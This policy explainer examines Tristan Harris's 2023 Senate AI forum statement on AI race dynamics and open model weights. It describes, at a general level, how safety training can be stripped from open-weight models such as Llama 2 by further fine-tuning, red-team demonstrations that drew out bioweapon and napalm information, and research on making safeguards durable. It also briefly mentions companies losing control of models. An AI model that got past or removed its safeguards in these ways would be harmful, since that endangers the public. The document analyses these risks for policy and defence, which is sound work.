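# Tristan Harris's written statement to the first Senate AI Insight Forum (September 2023)

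## What was the first AI Insight Forum, and what did Harris submit to it?

On 13 September 2023, United States senators held a closed meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) with the heads of the largest technology companies and some of their critics. It was the first of nine AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, convened between September and December. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, took part and submitted a written statement. In it, he warned that competition pushes AI developers to neglect safety, and that it is dangerous to release model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. He asked Congress to make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause and to set binding safety requirements.

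### A forum in place of a hearing

When Schumer announced his plans for AI in June 2023, he wanted a different format because the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not be enough, Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, published by the news site Tech Policy Press. In a committee hearing, members normally question witnesses in public, and a transcript usually follows.

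Part of the reason was jurisdiction. Senate committees divide their work by policy area, and AI spans defence, labour, copyright, elections and much else. The forums' hosts, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said in their 2024 policy roadmap that the technology does not fit neatly under any single committee. Schumer also acknowledged how little Congress knew. The Associated Press reporter Jalonick (2023), in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*, quotes him as saying that "in many ways, we're starting from scratch". Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) reports him saying that legislators should first learn what they could from experts and then turn the ideas into legislation.

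Three senators hosted the forums with Chuck Schumer: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four had already held three briefings for senators only over the summer, the last one classified. They intended the forums to inform the committees, which would still have to write any bills.

A week before the first forum, Schumer promised "a meeting unlike any other that we have seen in the Senate" in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*. The format, at least, fit that description. By Miller's count, more than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the chamber, came to the Kennedy Caucus Room to listen (Axios (2023) has "more than 60"). The rules did not allow them to ask questions, and the hosts kept out the press and the public.

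The length of the meeting is unclear. Confino (2023), in *Fortune*, describes a three-hour meeting, while Miller notes that the second forum lasted three hours, half the time allotted to the first. Both could be right if the day had more than one session.

Members of both parties complained that the forum was closed. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, said that closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for making law, and asked why even reporters had to stay outside. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, attacked the event as a gathering of monopolists. Miller reports that some journalists called it scripted political theatre, and others asked how anyone could hold lawmakers or companies to account for what they said in private.

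Hawley could compare the forum with a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI legislation that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had led the day before. That hearing had industry and expert witnesses, and its full transcript is public. The record of the forum consists of official statements, guests' remarks to reporters, and leaks.

Warren's objection seems stronger than the hosts' case for candour, at least for a meeting that was supposed to prepare legislation. The hosts said that they wanted an "unvarnished" discussion between people who seldom meet, with senators moderating while the experts challenged one another. This did let Harris and his co-founder criticise Meta's language model with the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the room, which might never have happened at a hearing with separate panels. But the guests could have spoken frankly without the senators staying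 silent, and even if everyone's written statement had been published promptly.

### The guests and the show of hands

Sources disagree about how many people took part. Miller counts 22 invited guests. The working group's roadmap lists 31 participants. Neither explains the gap, but the names very probably do: nine organisations appear twice on the Senate's list. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Tesla each have a chief executive and a second person, as do the Motion Picture Association, the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The Center for Humane Technology is the ninth, with Harris and Aza Raskin. Take away one person from each pair and 22 remain. (Bill Gates, whom the list describes as Microsoft's former chief executive, counts separately.)

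The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) describes both Harris and Raskin as invited speakers, and in it both men recount what they told the senators.

The largest group of guests came from technology companies. Besides Zuckerberg, it included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Three union leaders attended, from the AFL-CIO federation, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild, as did Maya Wiley and Janet Murguía, who led civil rights organisations. Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury also attended. They were known for examining the failures of AI systems already in use, whereas Harris was worried about catastrophic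 risks.

Miller estimates that around 60 per cent of the participants were prominent figures from technology companies. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who spoke at the fourth forum, told Tech Policy Press that she was unhappy with the balance of the first because it was perhaps the most visible. She thought the later forums were better balanced.

The guests discussed deepfakes in elections, jobs, national security, privacy and high-risk uses of AI. According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, Musk warned that AI could threaten civilisation, and Gates highlighted problems it might help to solve. Most accounts single out the moment when Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI and every guest raised a hand. Schumer told reporters about it that day, in remarks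 his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, and opened the second forum with the same story six weeks later.

The show of hands probably committed the guests to very little, since nobody had to say which rules they wanted, for whom, or with what penalties. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, agreed that Congress should engage with AI, but asked it to support innovation as well as safeguards. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, raised her hand too, and her union, AFT, said in a press release afterwards that Congress must not leave oversight to the companies that created the technology. These are quite different programmes. Miller reports that some guests wanted a new federal AI agency, while others preferred to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards.

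The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later softened the question in its roadmap's summary, writing that all attendees saw an important role for government in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". A company could agree to that and still oppose every bill that followed. The show of hands was therefore a useful opening for Harris, which he brought up himself with a reporter on the sidelines, but it did not amount to support for what he was asking for.

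### Harris and the Center for Humane Technology

Harris was a longtime critic of social media before he turned to AI. He studied computer science at Stanford, then worked at Google as a design ethicist, where he thought about how products steer their users' attention. In 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Raskin and Randima Fernando. The Center is a San Francisco nonprofit that presses for changes to the design and business models of consumer technology, which it blames for addiction, political polarisation and misinformation, among other harms. The Center, which had 17 staff in 2024, runs a podcast and courses and lobbies on policy.

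Harris reached a much larger audience in 2020 through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary in which he and other former technology employees explain how platforms profit from keeping people hooked. He was already a familiar critic of several companies represented at the forum when he turned to AI in the spring of 2023. He made his case mainly through "The AI Dilemma", a talk of a little over an hour with Raskin, which the Center released as a video on 5 April. They argued that AI companies were repeating the mistakes of social media with a more powerful technology.

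The Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* list gives an idea of how quickly its message travelled. It records an NBC interview in March about a "race to recklessness", a *New York Times* opinion essay two days later, and coverage in June of President Biden's meeting with AI experts in San Francisco. *Time* put Harris on its list of influential people in AI six days before the forum. This attention helps to explain his invitation, though it doesn't show that his claims about AI were right. He went to the Senate as an advocate and communicator rather than as someone who trains large models.

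Harris did not take part in any later forums. Neither he nor Raskin is on the Senate's list for the sixth forum, on liability, or the eighth, on catastrophic risk, though both forums covered his subjects.

### The written statement

A written statement here is the text a participant submitted to a forum. It is separate from their spoken remarks and is not sworn testimony.

A search found no public copy of Harris's statement, though one may exist. The appendix to the Senate roadmap is meant to link to participants' statements, and it does so for guests at all eight later forums, but it has no links for the 31 people listed for 13 September. Schumer's office published a page for the second forum, *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but no matching page for the first has turned up. The Center's media list also omits the statement. The available outline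 consists of two warnings, about competition and about model weights, and two requests, for liability and for mandatory guardrails. The statement's length, exact wording and order of argument are unknown.

The warning about competition refers to "race dynamics," in which each developer cuts safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead.

A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, or it can publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. At an event recorded in CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, a Commerce Department official used the term in the same sense, for advanced models whose key parameters are openly available.

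The choice matters because whoever holds the weights can try to strip out the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, wrote in a statement to the sixth forum that access to weights helps malicious users remove safeguards, and that a company cannot regain control of the weights once they are out. Arnold added that open release is a major source of innovation, and that getting the balance right would be difficult.

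Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes. It works mostly after the fact, through lawsuits or the fear of them. Mandatory guardrails are safety requirements that the law makes a developer meet before or during a model's release. The Center for Humane Technology has since specialized in liability, and its *Policy in Action* describes a framework for AI liability that its staff have been promoting to legislators.

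On 12 September, the Biden administration announced that eight more companies had agreed to a set of voluntary, non-binding safety commitments, joining seven that had signed in July. The commitments included testing thoroughly before release and telling users when content was AI-generated. The chief executives of three of the new signatories, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, attended Schumer's forum the next morning, where nobody proposed or promised further commitments.

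The details of Harris's case have to come from his spoken accounts that week rather than from the document. The fullest is the podcast episode, which the Center released on 18 September. Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'* carries an interview from the sidelines of the forum, and in Politico's *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'* he and Raskin explain why they think Washington has to move faster. These accounts are good evidence of what Harris believed in September 2023 but weaker evidence of what he wrote for the Senate, because people speak more loosely than they write. In the podcast, for example, Harris said that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could not find security vulnerabilities in computer code. The Center had to attach a correction saying that it could, though GPT-4 was far better at it.

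## Why did Harris say that competition makes AI unsafe?

Without the text, "The AI Dilemma" and Harris's 2023 interviews are the best guide to the reasoning behind the statement's warning about race dynamics.

In the talk, Harris and Raskin set out three "rules of technology". The first is that a new technology creates responsibilities that nobody had before. Mass-produced cameras, for example, led American lawyers to work out a right to privacy. The second is that if the technology also confers power, it starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate.

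According to the talk, AI companies are racing for market dominance, and in particular for a place in people's daily lives. Harris said that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was putting a chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar, and Snapchat had just added one to its app, which is popular with teenagers. When Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with a man 18 years older, the chatbot responded as though the trip were good news.

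A more careful company would have tested that conversation before launch. Harris's concern is that testing takes time, and users meanwhile go to whoever launched first. On Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic* that year, he said that a company that doesn't race to get people onto its platform will lose to the companies that do. At the forum, he told Fox Business that once one company releases a capability, the others have to release more, and he called this "the race to release".

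Competition is why Harris had little faith in voluntary promises. A chief executive may sincerely want to slow down, but their promise binds only their own company. On the podcast, Harris said to look for "not bad guys, but bad games". In the talk, he asked for a negotiated agreement to slow the public deployment of large language models while research continued.

Harris gave less support for the claim that companies cut safety, rather than profit or polish. In the talk he said that thirty people were building AI for every one working on safety. In 2025, in DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI*, he cited a thousand-to-one gap in money. The two ratios don't show a trend, because one counts people and the other money. Neither ratio shows how much companies would spend on safety if they had no rivals.

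### The social media parallel

Harris's comparison with social media also comes from the talk and the interviews, not from the known outline of the statement.

In their talk, Harris and Raskin describe social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software already selected what each person saw. The platforms competed for attention by tuning that software to keep people scrolling, which their engineers thought was harmless. Harris and Raskin blame the result for addiction, polarisation and even the breakdown of democracy. They conclude that treating the harms one at a time doesn't work, because the competition keeps producing more. They also argue for acting early, because teenagers, journalists and political campaigns came to depend on the platforms before anyone had regulated them.

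Harris was partly drawing on his own failures. He told Emerson Collective's podcast that in 2013 he had tried to raise the risks with friends in the industry, including founders of Instagram, but hadn't pushed hard enough. In his earlier testimony to lawmakers, *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, he wrote that he had failed to change Google from the inside because companies lack the right incentive, and that only outside pressure creates the conditions for change.

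The parallel with social media is good evidence that a race can produce harm that no participant wanted, but it is weaker as a forecast for AI. A social media platform earned more the longer people scrolled, so harm and revenue rose together. A business that buys an AI model to handle its accounts wants the model to behave well, and will probably switch supplier if it doesn't. The comparison works best for companion chatbots, which compete for attention in much the same way. Catastrophic risks pose a different problem, because most of the people who would be hurt are not the company's customers.

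### A two-firm example

To illustrate, suppose two firms each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell gives firm A's profit first and firm B's second, using invented numbers.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

A earns more by going fast, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful, and if B goes fast, A earns 3 by going fast and nothing by being careful. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and earn 3, although each would prefer that both were careful and earned 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

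Now suppose the law fines any firm 4 for going fast. A fast firm then earns 4 against a careful rival and loses 1 against another fast firm. Being careful is better in both cases, so both firms are careful, each earns 6, and neither pays the fine.

A small penalty may not be enough to make both firms careful. With a penalty of 2.5, a firm that goes fast against a careful rival earns 5.5, less than the 6 it would earn by being careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 0.5 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Each firm then wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so they could end up both careful or both fast. Firms will also discount a penalty they might escape, so a fine of 8 that is imposed half the time deters them only as much as a certain fine of 4. Liability is one way to impose such a penalty.

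The example assumes that the firms cannot make an enforceable agreement and that outsiders bear most of the harm. If a fast firm had to pay for all the damage it caused, the payoffs in the table would already include that penalty. The example also assumes that the firms choose only once. Rivals who meet year after year can sometimes keep each other careful by threatening to retaliate, but only if they can see each other's shortcuts, and the threat is less likely to work if one of them expects to win permanently.

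*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more elaborate model, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team can give up some safety for speed, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival winning. Both range from 0 to 1. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

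If the leader is ahead by 0.2, on a scale where dropping all precautions is worth 1, then with full enmity it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With half the enmity, it chooses 0.4. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the risk and, more surprisingly, that the risk grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

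Those percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner and a single moment of disaster. But it suggests that close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones, which Harris leaves out. Bostrom later applied a similar idea to openness. *Unbundling AI Openness* quotes his 2017 warning that openness could make winning "incompatible with using any safety method that incurs a delay". Releasing an AI model's weights also affects competition, because it helps trailing developers catch up.

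### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The table also shows the problem with a purely American rule. If only firm A faces the penalty of 4, A becomes careful and B goes fast. A then earns nothing, which is worse than the 3 it earned when both were racing. The most common objection to Harris's proposals is this same argument, with American companies as A and Chinese companies as B.

Harris and Raskin had answered the objection about China in the talk, before the forum. They said that they did not want to lose to China either, but that reckless deployment would cause America to lose by leaving its society too divided to function. They also said that Chinese companies tended to follow American ones quickly, often with the help of openly released models, so slower American releases would slow China as well. Their example was Facebook's new language model, which had leaked online within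 days of its release to researchers. American export controls were also slowing China. They said the Chinese government considered large language models unsafe and was keeping them from its public.

That last point was already out of date by the forum, because Baidu had opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the Chinese public two weeks earlier, on 31 August 2023. The claim that companies could deploy less and still do research at full speed is also doubtful, and it is hard to reconcile with Harris's own account of the race, in which deployment brings users and market position. The argument about fast followers is stronger, although it applies mainly to models that others can download or copy.

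Some China specialists thought the premise was wrong. In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models trailed American ones, depended heavily on foreign research and hardware, and were also held back by political censorship. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI at home without losing its lead. Alongside its account of the forum, the Center for Humane Technology recommended its podcast episode with Ding and the journalist Karen Hao.

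This was a reasonable reading of 2023, but it was never going to last. By 2025, DLD was naming DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside Google, Anthropic and Meta as companies rapidly improving their models. Harris's later answer depends less on China being behind. In a television interview quoted in the Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI's Plans for Erotica*, he said that the real race was about "who's better at applying and governing" the technology. This may be right about which society ends up better off, but it doesn't help much if the worry is military, or if a careless developer in any country could cause a global disaster.

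### Can companies compete on safety?

Harris also treats caution as purely a disadvantage, when it can attract customers, staff and goodwill. Suppose that a careful firm facing a fast rival earns 4 instead of nothing, because some customers prefer it. Going fast is then no longer always the best choice. But if both firms were careful, either could still gain by speeding up. The game settles with one careful firm and one fast one, so reputation can support a careful company without ending the race.

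Competition also rewards companies only for what customers can see. News outlets report on a chatbot that encourages a 13-year-old, but the public may never learn that a company skipped testing whether its AI would help with biological weapons.

Anthropic has tried harder than most to get AI companies to compete on safety. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its current policy commits it to match rivals' protective measures if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. A rival that raises its standards can therefore lead Anthropic to raise its own, though the cost condition limits how far.

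### What happened to the voluntary commitments

Anthropic's record is the best test of Harris's claim because the company made one of the clearest promises and then withdrew it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, dates from 19 September 2023, six days after the forum. In it, Anthropic committed to stop scaling its models temporarily or delay their deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its safety procedures.

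On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy, without the commitment to pause. Anthropic argues in the policy document that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan had been a guest at Schumer's eighth forum, on catastrophic risk. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

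This is very close to what Harris had said would happen. Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals, but its explanation is not the only evidence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. OpenAI had added a similar escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

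Anthropic changed its safety policy but did not drop it. GovAI, a research organisation whose first reaction was rather negative, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. It turned some stricter protections, such as a demanding standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added published risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

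Anthropic has met at least one of the new goals early. It had promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026. That counts in its favor, but Harris expected promises to fail when keeping them meant holding back a product while rivals sold theirs, and this goal didn't require that.

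Other companies' promises have the same weakness. In August 2026 Vermont senator Bernard Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, after all three had lost control of models that summer. He quoted 2025 pledges by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their systems reached a "critical" level of risk without adequate safeguards, and accused the companies of betraying them. The accusation is hard to prove. Sanders thought that AI had reached the critical level, but the Meta pledge he quotes depends on an assessment, which a voluntary pledge leaves to the company. A firm under competitive pressure can therefore technically keep its pledge by never concluding that its systems have reached that level.

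Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company did this alone, although it had said in February that pausing alone made little sense. This pause, only days old, is the best evidence against Harris, because it should not have happened if competition left firms no choice.

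The pause is narrower than the 2023 promise, which also covered scaling, but it is close to what Harris asked for in the talk, which was slower public deployment with research continuing. He said that a single company could not stop the race by slowing down, but never that it could not slow down. Anthropic's chief executive seems to agree that restraint by one firm is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps and writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

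## Is releasing model weights as dangerous as Harris said?

Harris based his second warning on the fact that a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Anthropic could pause its releases in November 2026 because it still controlled its models, but a company that has already published a model's weights does not have that option.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which Harris and Raskin had described in their talk, had already worried Congress. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg about it in June 2023. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes their complaint that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". Their letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023) opens with fairly ordinary harms, such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and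 asks how Meta had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse.

Whoever has the weights can also remove the safeguards. Safety training adjusts the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so further training can undo it. Seven weeks after the forum, Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Some users did not need to do this, because Meta had also published Llama 2 without safety training.

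Finally, the developer cannot see what people do with a model they run on their own machines. A company that keeps its weights private can log requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Its safeguards also fail. In 2023, for example, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology gave a user a recipe for napalm. But the company that runs such a chatbot can detect the failure and fix it for every user at once.

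### The exchange over Llama 2

To support this argument at the forum, Harris said his engineers had gotten Llama 2, which Meta had released two months earlier, to give instructions for making anthrax. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such information anyway. Accounts of the exchange differ on almost all other details.

*The Washington Post* reported the exchange first, on the day of the forum. In its version, Harris said that his team had removed Meta's safety controls with $800 and a few hours of work. He said the model then gave instructions for a biological weapon, which the newspaper did not identify. Zuckerberg answered that the information was available on the internet.

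A more detailed version came out the following week, from two senators who were present and another person familiar with the meeting. They identified the weapon as anthrax. They said Harris's engineers had taken the model for a "test drive" and gotten the answer after some prompting, but did not mention a modified model or a price. They also recalled Zuckerberg saying that a guide was available on YouTube. Harris denied this, and said that even if such guides existed, they would not match the model's level of detail. One of the senators called it one of the only moments in the meeting that caught people's attention, though the forum then moved on to the next speaker.

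Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* summarises a March 2024 Politico report that Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search while the room laughed. An anonymous official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be".

The earlier accounts are probably more reliable about what the two men said, because the people in the room had had less time to forget or embellish it. Who came off better is a matter of opinion, and the same exchange could have alarmed a senator and made someone else laugh.

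Whether the engineers prompted the model or modified it matters more than the laughter. If a few prompts were enough, the demonstration showed that Llama 2 had weak safeguards, and a closed model might have failed too. If the engineers retrained the model, the demonstration showed a problem specific to open weights, because users of a closed model cannot retrain it beyond what its developer allows. The *Post*'s version therefore supports Harris's argument much better than the senators' version. Two people familiar with Meta said privately that any large language model of that size would produce such answers unless its developer restricted it, and that companies do restrict their commercial products.

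Neither version shows that the instructions would have worked. No account mentions a biologist checking them, and there is some reason to doubt them. In July 2023, Anthropic's Amodei told a Senate hearing that AI tools could fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, but only "incompletely and unreliably", and Anthropic's models were considerably more capable than Llama 2. Harris showed that the safeguards failed, but not that Llama 2 could help someone build a weapon.

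### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg defended releasing model weights more fully in his prepared remarks for the forum than in his retort. He said that Meta were not "zealots" about open source and that closed models were good too. He gave four reasons for publishing models like Llama 2, some stronger than others.

His most persuasive reason is that releasing weights gives more people access to the best models. If only a few companies hold them, everyone else has to accept those companies' prices and rules. With the weights, a university or small firm can adapt a model for its own purposes and keep its data in-house, and outside researchers can study the model directly. In its response to a Commerce Department consultation, Meta (2024) added that openness leads to safer products, faster innovation and a larger market. Although Meta benefits when other people build on its technology,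 they benefit too.

Zuckerberg also argued that open-source software is generally safer because more people can find its flaws and share the fixes. This works for ordinary software, where the user wants the fix, as a hospital does when its database software has a security hole. But someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards will not install an update that restores them. Outside scrutiny can still expose weaknesses before the next release, and it helps honest users of the current one.

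His point about safeguards has a similar gap. He said Meta could select the training data, test the model and work with cloud companies that add filters to the versions "most people will actually use". Harris was worried about the few people who would avoid those versions.

Zuckerberg's remaining reason was that he wanted American companies to set the standard, and he noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He was right that other countries would publish models whatever Meta did. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so an American ban on releasing weights would remove the American alternatives and leave the strongest models available for download. The same objection about China arises in the debate over race dynamics, but it is stronger here because a user anywhere can switch to a foreign model within minutes.

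### How much does a model add?

The dispute is over how much a model adds to what a person can already find and do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this "marginal risk". Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine, and assessing whether existing defences would stop the extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research so far was not good enough to settle the matter. The Commerce Department reached a similar view in July 2024 and recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for now.

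One early experiment used Llama 2 itself. In *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (2023), Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked participants to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus, using the ordinary model and a version without its safeguards. The ordinary model usually refused, while the other version gave some participants nearly all the key information. This supports Harris's point about the safeguards, but no group worked with a search engine alone, so the experiment does not resolve Zuckerberg's objection.

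Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a much better test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone in a real laboratory, on tasks that stood in for the practical skills a weapon-maker might need. Good instructions were evidently not enough to make most novices capable of the work. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

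This is the best evidence for Zuckerberg's side, but those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI hindered people) to 2.62.

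An effect of that size could still matter. To use invented numbers, suppose 200 people attempt an attack over some period, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills a million people. The expected number of successes is 0.02. If a model makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that number rises to 0.028, and the extra 0.008 corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths. If the model doesn't help, there are no extra expected deaths. The trial's result is compatible with both cases. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try, but an open-weight model that never refuses might encourage more people to try.

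The AI models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have since become more worried about their newest ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers help with weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher one covers novel weapons. Anthropic first applied the protections for the lower threshold in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached it. In a planning exercise on paper, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

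These results don't contradict Hong and colleagues, because a model can greatly improve a written plan and still leave a novice unable to carry it out. Anthropic's threshold is a precautionary judgement about when to add protections, so reaching it doesn't mean that amateurs have succeeded in a laboratory. The judgement is still notable because a company has no commercial reason to call its own product dangerous enough to need extra filters, though some critics suspect that such warnings also serve as advertising.

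Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, so Anthropic can filter and monitor its use. But open-weight models are only months behind. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. Even if the lag is now several times longer, open-weight models with roughly the general ability of Claude Opus 4 have been available for some time, and one that matches Opus 5.5 will probably follow in 2027. General ability is an imperfect guide to skill in biology, especially if a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Still, governments have to prepare defences in the short time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

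The lag also affects how much risk a particular release adds. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little. Most of the danger comes from the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, because nobody can reverse that release. Harris's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a developer at the front of the field than to one catching up. His example, Llama 2, was weak because it was well behind the best closed models and probably added little to what a determined person could already find. His broader warning has become more convincing as models have improved.

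The senators who hosted the forum, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, took the possibility seriously. In their 2024 roadmap, they wanted a way to determine when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Developers could not lawfully publish the weights of a classified system.

### Can safeguards survive modification?

Much of Harris's argument depends on safeguards being easy to remove, and researchers have tried to make this harder. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined early defences whose inventors had reported that they withstood extensive retraining, and found that small changes to the attack defeated them.

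A newer approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They then attacked the models by training them further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times better than earlier defences. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer noticeably.

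This is the most promising answer to Harris so far, because someone who downloads the weights cannot recover the hazardous knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information if a user supplied it, for example through a search tool. If Zuckerberg was right that such information is easy to find online, a user can find it and give it to the model. The experiment used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of what its developers removed. Filtering also protects the public only if every developer of the most capable open-weight models adopts it, because anyone who wants an unfiltered model needs only one.

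### Meta's later position

At the forum, Zuckerberg said Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems got close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For a while the company seemed to be doing so. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and the company later did not release the weights of its advanced Muse Spark model.

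On 10 August 2026 Meta changed course again. It published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and said that a version of Muse Spark would follow within weeks. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) describes this as a return to the company's old strategy. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on a laptop. People can therefore use it without expensive hardware, and without the cloud companies' filters that Zuckerberg relied on in 2023.

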